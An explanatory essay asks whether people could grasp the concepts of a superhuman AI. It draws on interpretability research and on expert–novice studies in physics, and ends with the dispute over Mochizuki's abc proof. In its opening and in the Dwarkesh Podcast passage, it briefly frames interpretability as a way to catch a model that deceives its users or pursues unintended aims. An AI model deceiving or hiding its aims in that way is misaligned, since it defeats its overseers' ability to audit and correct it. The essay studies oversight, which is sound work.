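# Can people understand the concepts of an AI more capable than any human?

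## The argument and the terms it uses

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained AI model, with the aim of explaining its behaviour to people. Among other things, researchers hope to find out whether a model is deceiving its users, or pursuing an aim its developers never intended, before it does any harm. Many doubts about the field concern its tools, which are still crude. Another doubt is that even if perfect tools could show everything that goes on in a model far more capable than any human, the model might use concepts that people could understand only in part or not at all.

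One way to make this plausible starts from people. A leading physicist can explain her work to a patient, intelligent friend for an evening or for a year. The friend will come away with something, but not with what the physicist has. If that much gets lost between two humans, more should get lost between a human and a machine that outstrips them both. A concept, for this purpose, is a unit of knowledge that its holder can apply to new cases, whether the holder is a person or a model. In steps, the argument runs:

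1. Some concepts of leading experts are only partly graspable to other people, however well the experts explain them.
2. The shortfall grows with the gap in ability.
3. Models far beyond human ability will rely on concepts further from any human than the physicist's are from a layperson.
4. Interpretability works only if some human grasps the concepts that do the work in the model.

Conclusion: interpretability of such models will be limited, even with tools that show everything inside them.

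Premise 1 is a claim about people, so one can test it on people. Premise 2 extrapolates from Premise 1 and treats ability as a single quantity. That is doubtful for machines. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites the OpenAI scientist Jakub Pachocki for the point that AI systems can exceed humans on some dimensions while merely differing from them on others. Premise 3 is a forecast. Premise 4 contains the vaguest word in the argument, "grasps". The conclusion follows if catching a dangerous model takes a full grasp of its concepts, but not if a partial grasp is enough.

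The argument is about the inside of models. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* discusses a related worry, that AI systems will produce scientific results in concepts that do not map onto human ones. It treats this worry as separate from interpretability, but both depend on premises 1 to 3, so evidence about whether people can follow a machine's results is relevant to both.

### What researchers can see inside a model

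A neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI models, is a long chain of arithmetic. A language model turns text into lists of numbers, then multiplies and adds them in successive layers to predict the next word. The multipliers, called parameters, are set during training. The intermediate results, called activations, change with every input. Researchers can read every activation, but the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda said in an interview with Robert Wiblin that nobody knows what the numbers mean. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to the position of a physicist who can measure and move every atom at will but would still need a theory of the weather.

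Researchers first hoped to find single neurons that matched single concepts, but mostly did not. A concept tends to correspond to a pattern across many neurons, or a direction in the space of activations. *The Story So Far*, Astral Codex Ten's 2026 guide to the field, illustrates this with a toy model of three neurons. Researchers run many texts about cats through the model and average the activations to get, say, [0.8, 0, 0.35]. If a new text produces [0.4, 0.1, 0.2], its activations point in almost the same direction as the average (the cosine of the angle between the two is 0.97, where 1 means an identical direction), so the text probably has to do with cats. A text that produces [0, 0.9, 0.1] has a cosine of 0.04, so it probably doesn't. This kind of detector is called a linear probe. Real models have thousands of dimensions, and researchers often fit the probe to labelled examples with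 and without the concept, but the principle is the same.

A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about cats, but not that the model uses it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, adapting criteria from Jacqueline Harding, therefore add two conditions. Deleting the information should make the model worse at tasks that need it, and planting the information where it doesn't belong should cause a predictable mistake, such as taking a text about dogs for one about cats. A direction that meets all these conditions is a feature, meaning that it stands for something and affects what the model does.

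Another weakness of probes matters more for the argument: a researcher must already have a concept to build a probe for it. Pierucci and colleagues suspect that this skews the whole field. Studies keep finding familiar concepts such as refusal, sentiment and truthfulness inside models, perhaps because researchers looked for them. One alternative is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activations as a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero. Each non-zero entry is a candidate feature. Researchers don't have to name these features in advance, but they still have to name them afterwards, and they commonly judge these methods by whether they can attach sensible human labels to the results.

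Researchers look for features in order to explain a model, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two standards for such explanations. A behaviourally faithful explanation yields the same outputs as the model, and an explanatorily faithful one also matches the steps in between. For example, a schoolchild who assumes that a pocket calculator uses long multiplication will predict its answers correctly but be wrong about how it gets them. Safety requires the stricter standard, because two mechanisms that agree on every tested input can produce different outputs on an untested one.

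How much a person has to understand depends on the purpose. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger (2019) gave his interpretation of the views of Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, and listed four uses for interpretability. Developers could audit a model for flaws before release, design models deliberately instead of by trial and error, or reward a model in training for how it reached an answer. The fourth use is what Olah calls microscope AI, in which people never let the model act and only study what it has learned about the world. An auditor might need to recognise only a few dangerous concepts, but microscope AI is useless to people who can't understand what the model has learned. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes for something similar to microscope AI in biology, where models predict DNA and protein sequences from patterns that people find hard to understand.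 Present tools are far from adequate for either auditing or microscope AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, they are good enough to help a little but not good enough to rely on.

### Four tests of grasp

A person can understand a concept partially, so it helps to use four separate tests: whether they can recognise instances of it, apply it to new cases, explain why it works, and check other people's claims that use it. One example of a concept is entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system look the same from outside.

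Almost anyone who watches a film of milk spreading through coffee, and the same film reversed, can recognise which version runs towards higher entropy. It is harder to apply the concept, for example to predict that a rubber band warms up when someone stretches it quickly. Stretching straightens the tangled molecules and leaves them fewer possible arrangements, and the entropy they lose reappears as heat. Explaining why the air in a room never gathers in one half of it requires counting arrangements. With just 100 molecules, each equally likely to be on the left or the right, only one of the 2<sup>100</sup> (about 10<sup>30</sup>) possible arrangements puts them all on the left.

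Checking can defeat experts. In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being that opens a door between two chambers of gas for fast molecules going one way and slow ones going the other, and so heats one side and cools the other without doing any work. That would break the law that total entropy never falls. Physicists argued for about a century over where the mistake lay. (On the usual answer, the being has to store what it learns about the molecules, and wiping that memory costs at least as much entropy as it saved.)

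Someone who passes some of these tests and fails others has a partial grasp. For instance, many people learn that entropy is disorder. Using that slogan, they get the coffee example right but go wrong on salad dressing, where oil and water separate on their own. The separated dressing looks more orderly, but total entropy has increased.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes the recognition test for machine concepts. In one hypothetical case, a model teaches "superhuman chess concept 23" with examples and quizzes. The learner then predicts the concept in new board positions, and the score is how often the learner agrees with the model. This score is appealing largely because it is easy to compute. But a learner could score well by picking up a surface cue, as the believer in disorder does with the coffee, without knowing why the concept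 wins games.

Failing any of the tests would not show whether the limit is one of principle or of practice. A limit in principle means that no human could grasp the concept with any amount of time, teaching or tools, while a limit in practice means that people could grasp it, but not with the time or money available. Olah's picture of success shows how much practical limits can matter. By Hubinger's account, Olah imagines translating a network into code that is faithful to the model and readable by humans, though perhaps as large as the whole Linux kernel, which has some 40 million lines. At a thousand lines an hour, which is fast, one reader would need 40,000 hours, or about twenty working years. Even if people could understand every part of that code, it would be little help to a company deciding this month whether to release a model. A team could divide the reading, but then no single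 member would understand the whole program.

The argument's conclusion requires only that human understanding be limited in practice. The stronger claim, that humans could never understand some machine concepts, requires limits in principle, and it is easy to mistake evidence of practical limits for evidence of that claim.

### Machine concepts, human concepts and alien concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw two overlapping circles, one for the machine's concepts, $C_M$, and one for those of its human interpreter, $C_H$. The overlap, $C_M \cap C_H$, holds the concepts that both have, and the rest of the machine's circle, $C_M \setminus C_H$, holds the machine-only concepts. People could learn some of these given effort, translation or a good explanation. Alien concepts, $C_A$, are the machine-only concepts that matter to the model's behaviour and that no human could come to understand. If there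 are many of them, or if a few play an important role, Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the project of interpretability may be fundamentally flawed. The opposite view, which they call explanatory optimism, is that humans can understand all, or most, of what matters in a model's behaviour. They offer it as a conjecture and do not argue for it.

Been Kim, in the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, starts from the same two circles and concludes that people should enlarge theirs. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, described a small-scale example of this on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2024. His team had found three features for Base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. One responded to numerals and another to letters. The third made no sense to the team until a colleague who knew a lot about Base64 noticed that it picked out strings that decode into plain text characters. This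 concept was outside the circle of most of the team but inside one member's, so the argument needs to specify whose concepts the human circle contains.

The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, drew a pessimistic conclusion, that smarter models may require ever rarer specialists and that for some features there may be none. He also asked whether humans could understand what goes wrong in a very capable model at all, as they understand deception. Bricken answered that one can always describe a model more coarsely. An overseer who groups the three features together as "Base64" already knows most of what matters, and an unfamiliar feature that suddenly becomes active is a warning whatever it means. This is a fair reply about Base64, but it is weaker where the danger lies in details that the coarse description leaves out.

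Pierucci and colleagues use nearly the same picture with different letters. $M$ contains the distinctions that a model represents and uses, $H$ contains those that people can adequately relate to human concepts, and $X = M \setminus H$ contains the rest. Their definition of $X$ depends on whether an adequate human counterpart is "available", which leaves open whether people could acquire one. $X$ is therefore closer to the machine-only region than to the alien one. They also separate locating a representation from interpreting it. Researchers might find a direction in a model, measure when it is active and predict what happens when they alter it, without being able to say what it stands for.

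Pierucci and colleagues also offer a counting argument that $X$ is large. Call any set of a model's internal states a property. If there are infinitely many states, there are uncountably many properties but only countably many finite descriptions in any language, so some properties have no description. Real computers, however, store activations to finite precision. A model with $N$ possible states has $2^N$ properties, and a list with one yes or no per state describes any of them completely. The limit is therefore practical rather than theoretical, since the list may be far too long to use. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all of these properties are arbitrary sets of states that no model uses. Whether trained models rely on some properties that people can't describe is an empirical question that counting can't settle.

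### The idea in AI safety

Hubinger's 2019 post brought the worry to AI safety researchers through a curve by Olah, which plots how easy a model is to interpret against how strong it is. The curve starts high because very simple models are easy to interpret. For example, people can read the coefficients of a linear regression. The curve then drops because, Olah explained, middling models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. Stronger models have crisper concepts, so the curve climbs again. InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, is easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. Olah expected the curve to climb until models reach about human level, then fall for good as they start to use concepts that are "still crisp but now quite alien".

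That last fall on the graph represents premise 3. Hubinger thought it resulted from relying on an unaided human. If an "amplified" overseer, such as a person with AI assistants, did the work instead, interpretability might level off or even keep rising. His reply shifts the difficulty to the assistants, which may be able to give the person a verdict about the model without helping them understand it.

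In a later comment under the forum post *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Olah wrote that he had made the curve for a talk in about 2017 to express a vague intuition that might or might not be true. He had based it on some unsystematic observations of image models. A digit-reading network with no hidden layer is easy to understand, one with a single hidden layer is very hard, and larger ones are somewhat easier again. He also listed rival explanations for this pattern. Weak models may have memorised quirks of their data, or they may represent many features with the same few neurons, which would make them look muddled even if each feature is clear. The pattern may also be specific to vision.

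Nanda had raised the case of language in an exchange that the post reproduces. He said that tiny language models with a single layer are easier to read than large ones, which is the opposite of what Olah found with images. The post's author wondered whether one-layer models belong at the easy left end of the curve, before the drop. They may, but then the curve rules out little, because its horizontal axis has no scale and almost any finding fits somewhere along it. All the observations in the exchange concern the left and middle of the curve. The fall on the right, which the argument needs, began as a guess, though researchers have since tested whether larger models are easier to read.

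Hewitt and colleagues reach the same expectation by a different route in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*. They think explaining models through human concepts will succeed less and less as the models improve, because a model distils its concepts from trillions of words and a variety of training signals. David Manheim leaves two possibilities open. Superintelligence might scale to levels that are impossible to understand, or it might be bounded, as in chess, where people can mostly follow a superhuman program's games. He suspects the answer depends on the domain. If so, the shortfall in premise 2 would stop growing in some fields and keep growing in others.

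DelRivo's *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* asks which kinds of concept are likely to follow the downward part of Olah's curve. Everyday concepts probably won't, since there may be no better way to tell dogs from other things than by the features people already use. Theoretical concepts probably will, since humans keep replacing their own. People have developed new representations for fundamental physics since the ancient Greeks, but hardly any for dogs. DelRivo expects the same of specialised concepts invented for a purpose, such as the pawn in chess, because an AI will invent many in domains that people have never thought about. This narrows premise 3 considerably. An overseer may care more about an AI's concept of a lie than about its physics, and people might still understand its concept of a lie, or of a person, long after they had stopped understanding its physics.

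DelRivo illustrates the difficulty by imagining a present-day physicist who arrives in AD 500 with electronic devices and tries to explain how they work. This closely resembles the argument from leading physicists, which seems to have no established originator, but the two are not interchangeable. People in AD 500 had much the same brains as people now but lacked fifteen centuries of mathematics and experiment. A child of that time, raised and schooled today, could presumably learn what today's children learn. The example therefore illustrates a practical limit and is no evidence about differences in ability, on which premise 2 depends. That evidence has to come from comparing physicists with other people who are alive at the same time and have access to the same books and teachers.

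## What outsiders grasp of a physicist's concepts

Physics students are a good first test of premise 1, because they read the same textbooks as their professors and can ask them questions. *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981) compared eight physics PhD students with eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Without using pencil or paper, each person sorted 24 textbook problems on cards into piles by how they would solve them.

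The undergraduates and the PhD students both sorted the problems into between eight and nine piles on average, and both sorted them nearly the same way a second time. But the undergraduates mostly grouped problems by the objects in them. All eight paired two problems about rotating discs, and seven paired two about blocks on a slope. The PhD students mostly grouped problems by the physical law needed to solve them, such as conservation of energy or Newton's second law, even when the problems had nothing visible in common. They also took longer, 45 seconds per problem against 30, perhaps because they had to work out more before choosing a pile.

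Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems that featured the same objects but depended on different laws. One undergraduate made a pile called "Conservation of Energy" from two problems that mention energy but depend mainly on conservation of momentum. He knew the concept's name but used it as a surface cue, much like the person who thinks entropy is disorder. A fourth-year physics student was between novice and expert. He recognised that many problems were about forces, but made separate piles for forces with springs, forces with pulleys and forces on slopes.

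The difference matters when people try to solve something. In one problem, a block of mass $M$ falls onto a spring, and the question is how far the spring compresses at most. An expert who was thinking aloud suspected an energy problem as soon as she read that the block was dropped from a height. She then looked for a "before" and an "after", and equated the energy the block loses with the energy the spring stores. If the block starts at a height $h$ above a spring of stiffness $k$, and $x$ is the compression, this gives

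$$Mg(h + x) = \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$$

A novice trying to find how far a falling block would compress a spring remembered one formula for gravity, $F = Mg$, and another for springs, $F = -kx$. Because both contain $F$, he set them equal. But that gives the compression at which the block would eventually come to rest, not the lowest point it reaches, and it leaves out the height of the fall. For a one-kilogram block dropped half a metre onto a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, the novice's method gives about 1 centimetre, while the right answer is about 11.

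The novice had trouble even though he hadn't overlooked any part of the question. In a separate exercise, eight novices and eight graduate students circled the words that helped them judge how hard each problem was. The novices circled nearly all the words that the graduate students did. Both groups read "dropped from a height", but the graduate students inferred more from it.

These numbers are small, and the contrast between experts and novices may be less sharp than the 1981 study's fame suggests. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found that surface similarity also misleads experts, and that novices rely on it mostly but not always (*The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*). Mason and Singh gave a similar task to three introductory classes, and their findings contrasted with those of the 1981 study (*Categorization of Mechanics Problems by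 Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*).

### Why a definition is not enough

One reason the expert's concept is hard to hand over is chunking, the storing of many items in memory as one familiar unit. The classic demonstration comes from chess. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, let a master, a strong amateur and a beginner look at a position for five seconds and then asked them to set it up from memory. With middle-game positions of about 25 pieces, the master placed 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, the master lost his advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. (Later experiments found that strong players do keep a small advantage on random boards.)

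So the master had a stock of familiar patterns, not a much better memory in general. He put pieces down in quick bursts separated by pauses of two seconds or more, and more than three quarters of the multi-piece bursts were of three types, such as chains of pawns or a castled king with its defenders. Short-term memory holds only a handful of items, but for the master one item could be a whole group of pieces. His first burst averaged 3.8 pieces, against 2.4 for the beginner. He also remembered more bursts than the others, which Chase and Simon had not expected and which the simplest version of the theory doesn't explain.

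A beginner can learn the definition of a castled king in a minute, but the definition doesn't include the many variations that a master recognizes by sight. The master can't easily list them. Chase and Simon thought this kind of perception was too fast, and probably too unconscious, for a player to describe accurately. A common estimate is that a master knows about 50,000 patterns, though critics think that is too high. A beginner who learned 20 patterns a day and forgot none would need almost seven years to learn that many.

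Conservation of energy also has a one-sentence definition, but knowing the definition doesn't seem to be enough to use the concept. Chi and colleagues gave people three minutes to say everything they could about problems with inclined planes. One expert began with Newton's laws and conservation of energy and said when each applies. A novice listed the angle of the slope, the mass of the block and the friction, and mentioned conservation of energy only at the end, with no sign that he saw it as a way to solve problems. Chi's novices could have recited the law, but they lacked a large set of links between situations and the law, which people seem to build up mostly by working through cases.

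### How much of the failure is bad teaching?

Under Premise 1, some concepts are only partly graspable "however well the experts explain them", but undergraduates who have had one semester of mechanics may just have been taught poorly. The best evidence on this comes from the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test of Newtonian mechanics in ordinary language. A typical question is whether a lorry that hits a small car pushes on the car harder than the car pushes on the lorry. It doesn't. Many physics instructors refuse to put such questions in their exams because they consider them too simple.

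Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, collected results from 62 introductory courses, with 6,542 students, who took this test or its close predecessor before and after the course. Some classes started with much higher scores than others, so he compared them by the normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement that a class actually made:

$$g = \frac{\text{post} - \text{pre}}{100 - \text{pre}}$$

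Here "pre" and "post" are the class's average percentage scores. For example, a class that goes from 40% to 69% has gained 29 of a possible 60 points, so $g = 29/60 \approx 0.48$. This was the average for the 48 courses that made substantial use of "interactive engagement", in which students discuss problems or do experiments and get immediate feedback. The average for the 14 traditional courses, which relied on lectures and recipe-like lab work, was 0.23, enough to take the same class from 40% to only 54%.

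The quality of the lecturing seems to have mattered little. Hake cites an earlier study at Arizona State University by Halloun and Hestenes, in which four professors with very different styles produced essentially the same gain in basic knowledge. If "however well the experts explain" means however well they lecture, physics teaching supports premise 1. But students learned about twice as much when they spent more of their time doing things and less of it listening, an option premise 1 leaves out.

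We can roughly estimate how much of the shortfall was due to teaching. Students in traditional courses missed 77% of the possible improvement, those in interactive courses missed 52%, and those in the best single course, with a gain of 0.69, missed 31%. Switching from traditional to interactive teaching therefore typically removes about a third of the shortfall, and the best course removes about 60%. These are probably overestimates, because Hake relied on instructors to send in their results, and those with good results were more likely to do so. Students also differ. At Monroe Community College in New York, a night class gained 0.64 and a day class 0.47 with the same materials and methods, which their teacher attributed to the night students being older and more mature. Gains in his day classes also rose from 0.34 to 0.47 to 0.63 as he revised his workbook, although the last class had only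 15 students.

Von Korff, Archibeque and colleagues (2016), in *Secondary Analysis of Teaching Methods in Introductory Physics*, gathered published data on about 600 classes and 45,000 students and again found higher gains with interactive teaching. They also found that a class's gain was unrelated to its average score before the course or to the typical admission-test scores at its university. This is a difficulty for premise 2, because if the shortfall grows with the gap in ability, weaker classes should close less of it, and they didn't. But class averages can hide differences between individual students. Von Korff and colleagues mention an earlier study in which students with higher starting scores tended to gain somewhat more at three of four universities (the correlations ran from 0.15 to 0.33).

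Teaching can probably achieve more than it does now. *Relative benefits of different active learning methods to conceptual physics learning* (Sundstrom, Gambrell and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of interactive course. Scores rose by about 0.6 standard deviations where lecturers paused for students to discuss questions, and by about 1.2 where students spent most of the class working in groups at shared tables. The instructors had chosen their own methods, so some of the difference may come from which instructors chose which method.

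The remaining gap is still significant. After a semester of the better kind of teaching, the average class made only half the gain it could have, even though Newton published his laws in 1687 and the test covers only the basics. Physicists also still disagree about whether even a high score shows that a student has a unified concept of force.

### The sociologist who passed as a physicist

Newtonian mechanics is far from the concepts of a leading physicist. The sociologist Harry Collins came much closer to those. In 1972 he began interviewing physicists who were looking for gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space and time. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he spent more time with them than with any other group, including his fellow sociologists. He had no physics degree and could not do the calculations, help build the detectors or contribute to the papers. But he could talk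 about the physics over lunch, and he came to think this was a real kind of understanding. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) call it interactional expertise, the ability to speak a field's language without practising it. They call the ability to do the work contributory expertise.

*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes how Collins, a sociologist, tested his own understanding of the field. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, which Collins and a different physicist in the field each answered. Nine more gravitational-wave physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was by Collins. Seven said they couldn't tell which was which, and the other two picked Collins as the physicist. *Nature* reported the result in 2006 under the headline "Sociologist fools physics judges", though Collins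 says the exercise was a demonstration of understanding and not a hoax.

The obvious objection is that someone can talk fluently about physics without understanding it. The rules did favour talk, since they banned mathematical questions, and the organisers edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. The physicist and blogger Orzel (2006) pointed out that the questions were qualitative, and he didn't see "what the big deal is". Collins and Evans reply partly by defining "understanding" as the kind that conversation can test, and they accept that nobody learns to do physics from conversation.

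A better reply is an argument that Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, then director of the LIGO gravitational-wave observatory. Collins and Evans reproduce the exchange. Barish said that a prototype with 40-metre arms already had low enough noise, so the full-size detector, with 4-kilometre arms, would reach its target just by being longer. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of building up more laser light in the instrument. It had not, and Barish agreed that the big detector would need more light. Collins then asked whether power recycling could add noise of its own. "Of course," said Barish, though he regarded such noise as a matter of hard work, not a fundamental obstacle. Collins was drawing on the objections of a disaffected LIGO scientist, so the idea wasn't all his own. Still, he knew where it applied and pressed it against an expert who was answering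 back, which is hard to do with memorised phrases.

When Collins described this exchange in a book, he stopped just before his own question and invited readers to guess it. He told them that if they couldn't, they had less interactional expertise than he did, even if his clear explanation had made them feel otherwise. After an evening of good explanation, the physicist's friend is in the same position as the readers who couldn't guess.

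In 2015, after several years of less contact with the field, Collins tried a harder version. He answered eight new questions, and so did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Several groups then marked the answers without knowing who had written them. The highest possible score was 32.

| Who answered | Marked by gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by Collins | Marked by social scientists new to the subject |
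|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 23 | 19 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 11 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 28 | 20 |

The specialists ranked Collins just behind their colleagues and well ahead of everyone else. His marking separated the specialists from the rest about as clearly as theirs did, so he could both produce good answers and judge other people's. But he marked the physicists too low, in part because his knowledge was out of date. One question asked what a future detector would gain from being underground. Collins thought the main benefit was escaping changes in gravity caused by wind and shifting air, and that the physicists were wrong. His answer had been right a decade earlier, but physicists had since found that the air matters little and that the main problem is tiny ripples in the ground.

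The last column is relevant to testing whether a person has grasped a machine's concept. Markers who were new to the subject gave everyone roughly the same score. The social scientists who knew Collins's work were better at telling who understood it, although the specialists had given their group's own answers only 17. They gave the specialists and Collins 27 each, the astronomers 23 and the social scientists 20. Some acquaintance with a field may therefore be enough to tell roughly who understands it. If no human has even that much acquaintance with a concept, the model itself may be the only available examiner, as in the hypothetical chess quiz about "concept 23".

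### A ceiling or a cost?

Chi's undergraduates mostly failed to recognise which problems called for which law, and those who described how they would solve the problems also had trouble applying the laws. Hake's students had to apply Newton's laws to simple situations and partly succeeded. Neither study tested whether anyone could explain why a law holds or check someone else's reasoning. Collins could explain, apply and check when no mathematics was required, but his checking failed where he had not kept up with the field. These results show partial grasp and support a modest version of premise 1, that explanation alone usually leaves other people well short of the expert's grasp.

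To find a ceiling, researchers would have to teach the same people until they stopped improving, then show that no other kind of teaching helped. These studies all stopped much earlier. The PhD students in Chi's study had presumably once sorted problems like the undergraduates, and the fourth-year student seems to have been partway between the two. That doesn't prove that all the undergraduates could have reached the PhD students' level, because people who find physics very hard rarely start a PhD in it. Some people may well have ceilings that these data can't reveal. Collins's inability to calculate isn't evidence of a ceiling, since he never had a physicist's training.

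The astronomers' score may be the most telling result for the wider argument. They had physics training and worked in the same department as the gravitational-wave physicists, and there is no reason to think they were less able than the specialists. Yet the specialists gave them 19 out of 32, only two points more than the social scientists and six fewer than Collins. With so few people the exact numbers mean little, but the shortfall seems to have been tied much more closely to time spent with the field than to ability, whereas Premise 2 requires it to be tied to ability.

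Collins needed about a decade of immersion, with friendly experts correcting him, to talk like a specialist in one branch of physics. He began to lose the skill when he stopped meeting the experts. Someone who learned a model's concepts this way would have to repeat that effort whenever the developer replaced the model, unless the new one used much the same concepts.

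## Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture

Some of the world's best number theorists have spent years trying to follow Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, and they still disagree about whether it contains a proof. When a student can't work out how far a block compresses a spring, we know she is missing something, because an expert can work it out and anyone with a spring can check the answer. Pure mathematics has no such physical check, so it is harder to tell whether mathematicians who can't follow the argument are missing something or the argument is flawed.

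The proof concerns the abc conjecture, which David Masser and Joseph Oesterlé proposed in 1985. Take two positive whole numbers $a$ and $b$ with no common factor, and their sum $c$. Let $d$ be the product of the different primes that divide any of the three, each counted once. Usually $d$ is larger than $c$. For 5 + 16 = 21 the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so $d = 210$. But $d$ can be smaller if the numbers contain high powers of small primes. For 3 + 125 = 128, which is $3 + 5^3 = 2^7$, it is only 30. The conjecture is that such cases are rare. More exactly, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, only finitely many triples satisfy

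$$c > d^{\,1+\varepsilon}$$

For the second example, the right-hand side is about 117 when $\varepsilon = 0.4$, so the triple is an exception, but it is about 164 when $\varepsilon = 0.5$, so the triple is no longer one. A proof would connect addition and multiplication in a new way and could give a new route to Fermat's last theorem.

### Six hundred pages and a new vocabulary

On 30 August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a respected number theorist at Kyoto University, posted four papers on his web page that he said proved the conjecture. They were about 600 pages long in total and relied on many of his earlier papers. He called the theory inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT, and wrote it in terms that other number theorists didn't know, such as "Hodge theater", "Frobenioid" and "prime strip". The number theorist Jordan Ellenberg compared it to a paper "from the future, or from outer space",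 a remark that Scientific American's *Mathematical Proof That Rocked Number Theory Will Be Published* quoted in 2020.

Mochizuki declined every invitation to lecture on the work abroad, and several mathematicians, including his doctoral adviser Gerd Faltings, criticised him for not explaining it more clearly. In *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil (2012) wrote that an argument becomes a proof only when it convinces other mathematicians, and that convincing them is the author's job.

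At a workshop in Oxford in 2015, many specialists in neighbouring fields tried to understand the proof by reading Mochizuki's earlier papers and presenting them to one another. Kiran Kedlaya, who studied the theory for years, found the event enlightening but says it led to no breakthrough. According to *easy as abc* (2022), the proof was no clearer after another workshop in 2016. In Quanta Magazine's *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture* (2018), Ivan Fesenko, a supporter, counted between 12 and 18 mathematicians who had studied the proof in depth and believed it. But in the same article, the number theorist Brian Conrad said that nobody outside "Mochizuki's orbit" would vouch for it, even off the record.

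### The disputed step

Mochizuki gives a simplified picture of his strategy in *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026). It has two copies of the whole numbers, with each number $x$ in one copy matched to $x^N$ in the other. The copies share their multiplication under this matching. With $N = 2$, for example, 2 × 3 = 6 becomes 4 × 9 = 36. They don't share their addition, because 2 + 3 = 5 would become 4 + 9 = 25, which is false. The matching also stretches sizes, multiplying the logarithm of each number by $N$.

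IUT is supposed to describe both copies inside a common container, and to show there that the stretching barely changes a certain size $H$. If $H$ is nearly equal to $N$ times itself, $H$ must be small. Theorem 3.11 in the third paper describes the container, and Corollary 3.12 states the conclusion about sizes.

In the actual proof, $H$ is the size of a curve built from the triple $a$, $b$, $c$. Let $D$ be a quantity that depends, roughly, on which primes divide the three numbers and not on how often they do. Without most of its constants, the corollary amounts to

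$$-H \le D - N H$$

where $N$ is the average of the squares 1, 4, 9 and so on, up to a limit that depends on the curve. If the squares go up to 25, then $N = 11$, and rearranging gives $H \le D/10$. The primes would then limit the size of the numbers, which is the kind of bound that abc requires.

### A week in Kyoto

In March 2018 Peter Scholze, who won a Fields Medal that August, and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Scholze and Stix concluded in *Why abc is still a conjecture* that there was no proof and that small changes would not fix the argument.

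Scholze and Stix object to how the proof converts between copies of the numbers. Each copy has its own scale for measuring sizes, so comparing them requires conversion rates, like comparing prices in different currencies. If the rates are consistent, changing money through several currencies and back returns the original sum. Scholze and Stix found that consistent rates remove the factor $N$. The inequality then becomes $-H \le D - H$, or $0 \le D$, which is true of every triple and so limits nothing. Putting the squares back in makes the rates inconsistent, and a number converted once around the circle comes back multiplied by one of the squares.

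Scholze and Stix raised this at the end of the fourth day. On the fifth, Mochizuki answered that the rates do agree once one allows for "blurring", the margin of error built into the theory. They thought the blurring would have to be about as large as the squares, which would leave no useful bound.

To make their objection readable, Scholze and Stix translated Mochizuki's terms into ordinary ones. They wrote that choosing a Hodge theater is equivalent to choosing a copy of the original curve, and that one kind of Frobenioid is little more than a number line. They admitted that these were "radical simplifications", but said that Mochizuki had accepted some of them and had not convinced them in a week that the others were illegitimate.

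Mochizuki (2018), in *Comments on the Manuscript by Scholze-Stix Concerning Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUTCH)*, replied that Scholze and Stix had made strong negative claims without rigorous proofs. He also wrote, in a passage quoted in the Physics Forums thread *Shinichi Mochizuki's ABC Conjecture and Replication Crisis in Maths*, that the theory they were discussing was indeed "completely absurd and meaningless" but was not his theory. This defence has some substance, because his strategy depends on two copies that differ in their addition, and anyone who treats them as one copy may have discarded something essential to the argument. But he should be able to point to the line of the proof where the difference matters, and Scholze and Stix returned from their visit without such a line.

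*Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences*, a journal of which Mochizuki is chief editor, accepted the papers in February 2020 and published them in March 2021. He took no part in the review, as is normal when editors submit to their own journals. A colleague at the institute said the proof had not changed in response to the criticism, and Scholze said his judgment hadn't changed either. One mathematician, who spoke to *Scientific American* anonymously, felt sorry for the referees because a single referee had little chance of working out what was going on when the best people in the field had tried and failed.

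### Where the dispute stands at the end of 2026

Kirti Joshi, a mathematician at the University of Arizona, disagrees with both sides. The proof has to compare and average quantities across many distinct arithmetic structures. In his *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025), Joshi argues that Mochizuki never properly proved that these structures exist, and that Scholze and Stix noticed the problem but wrongly concluded that the structures can't exist. In a paper he still labels a work in progress, Joshi (2024) says that his own theory supplies the structures and completes the proof. Mochizuki has rejected Joshi's work. So even Joshi, who thinks the general approach succeeds, doesn't think Mochizuki's published papers contain a complete proof.

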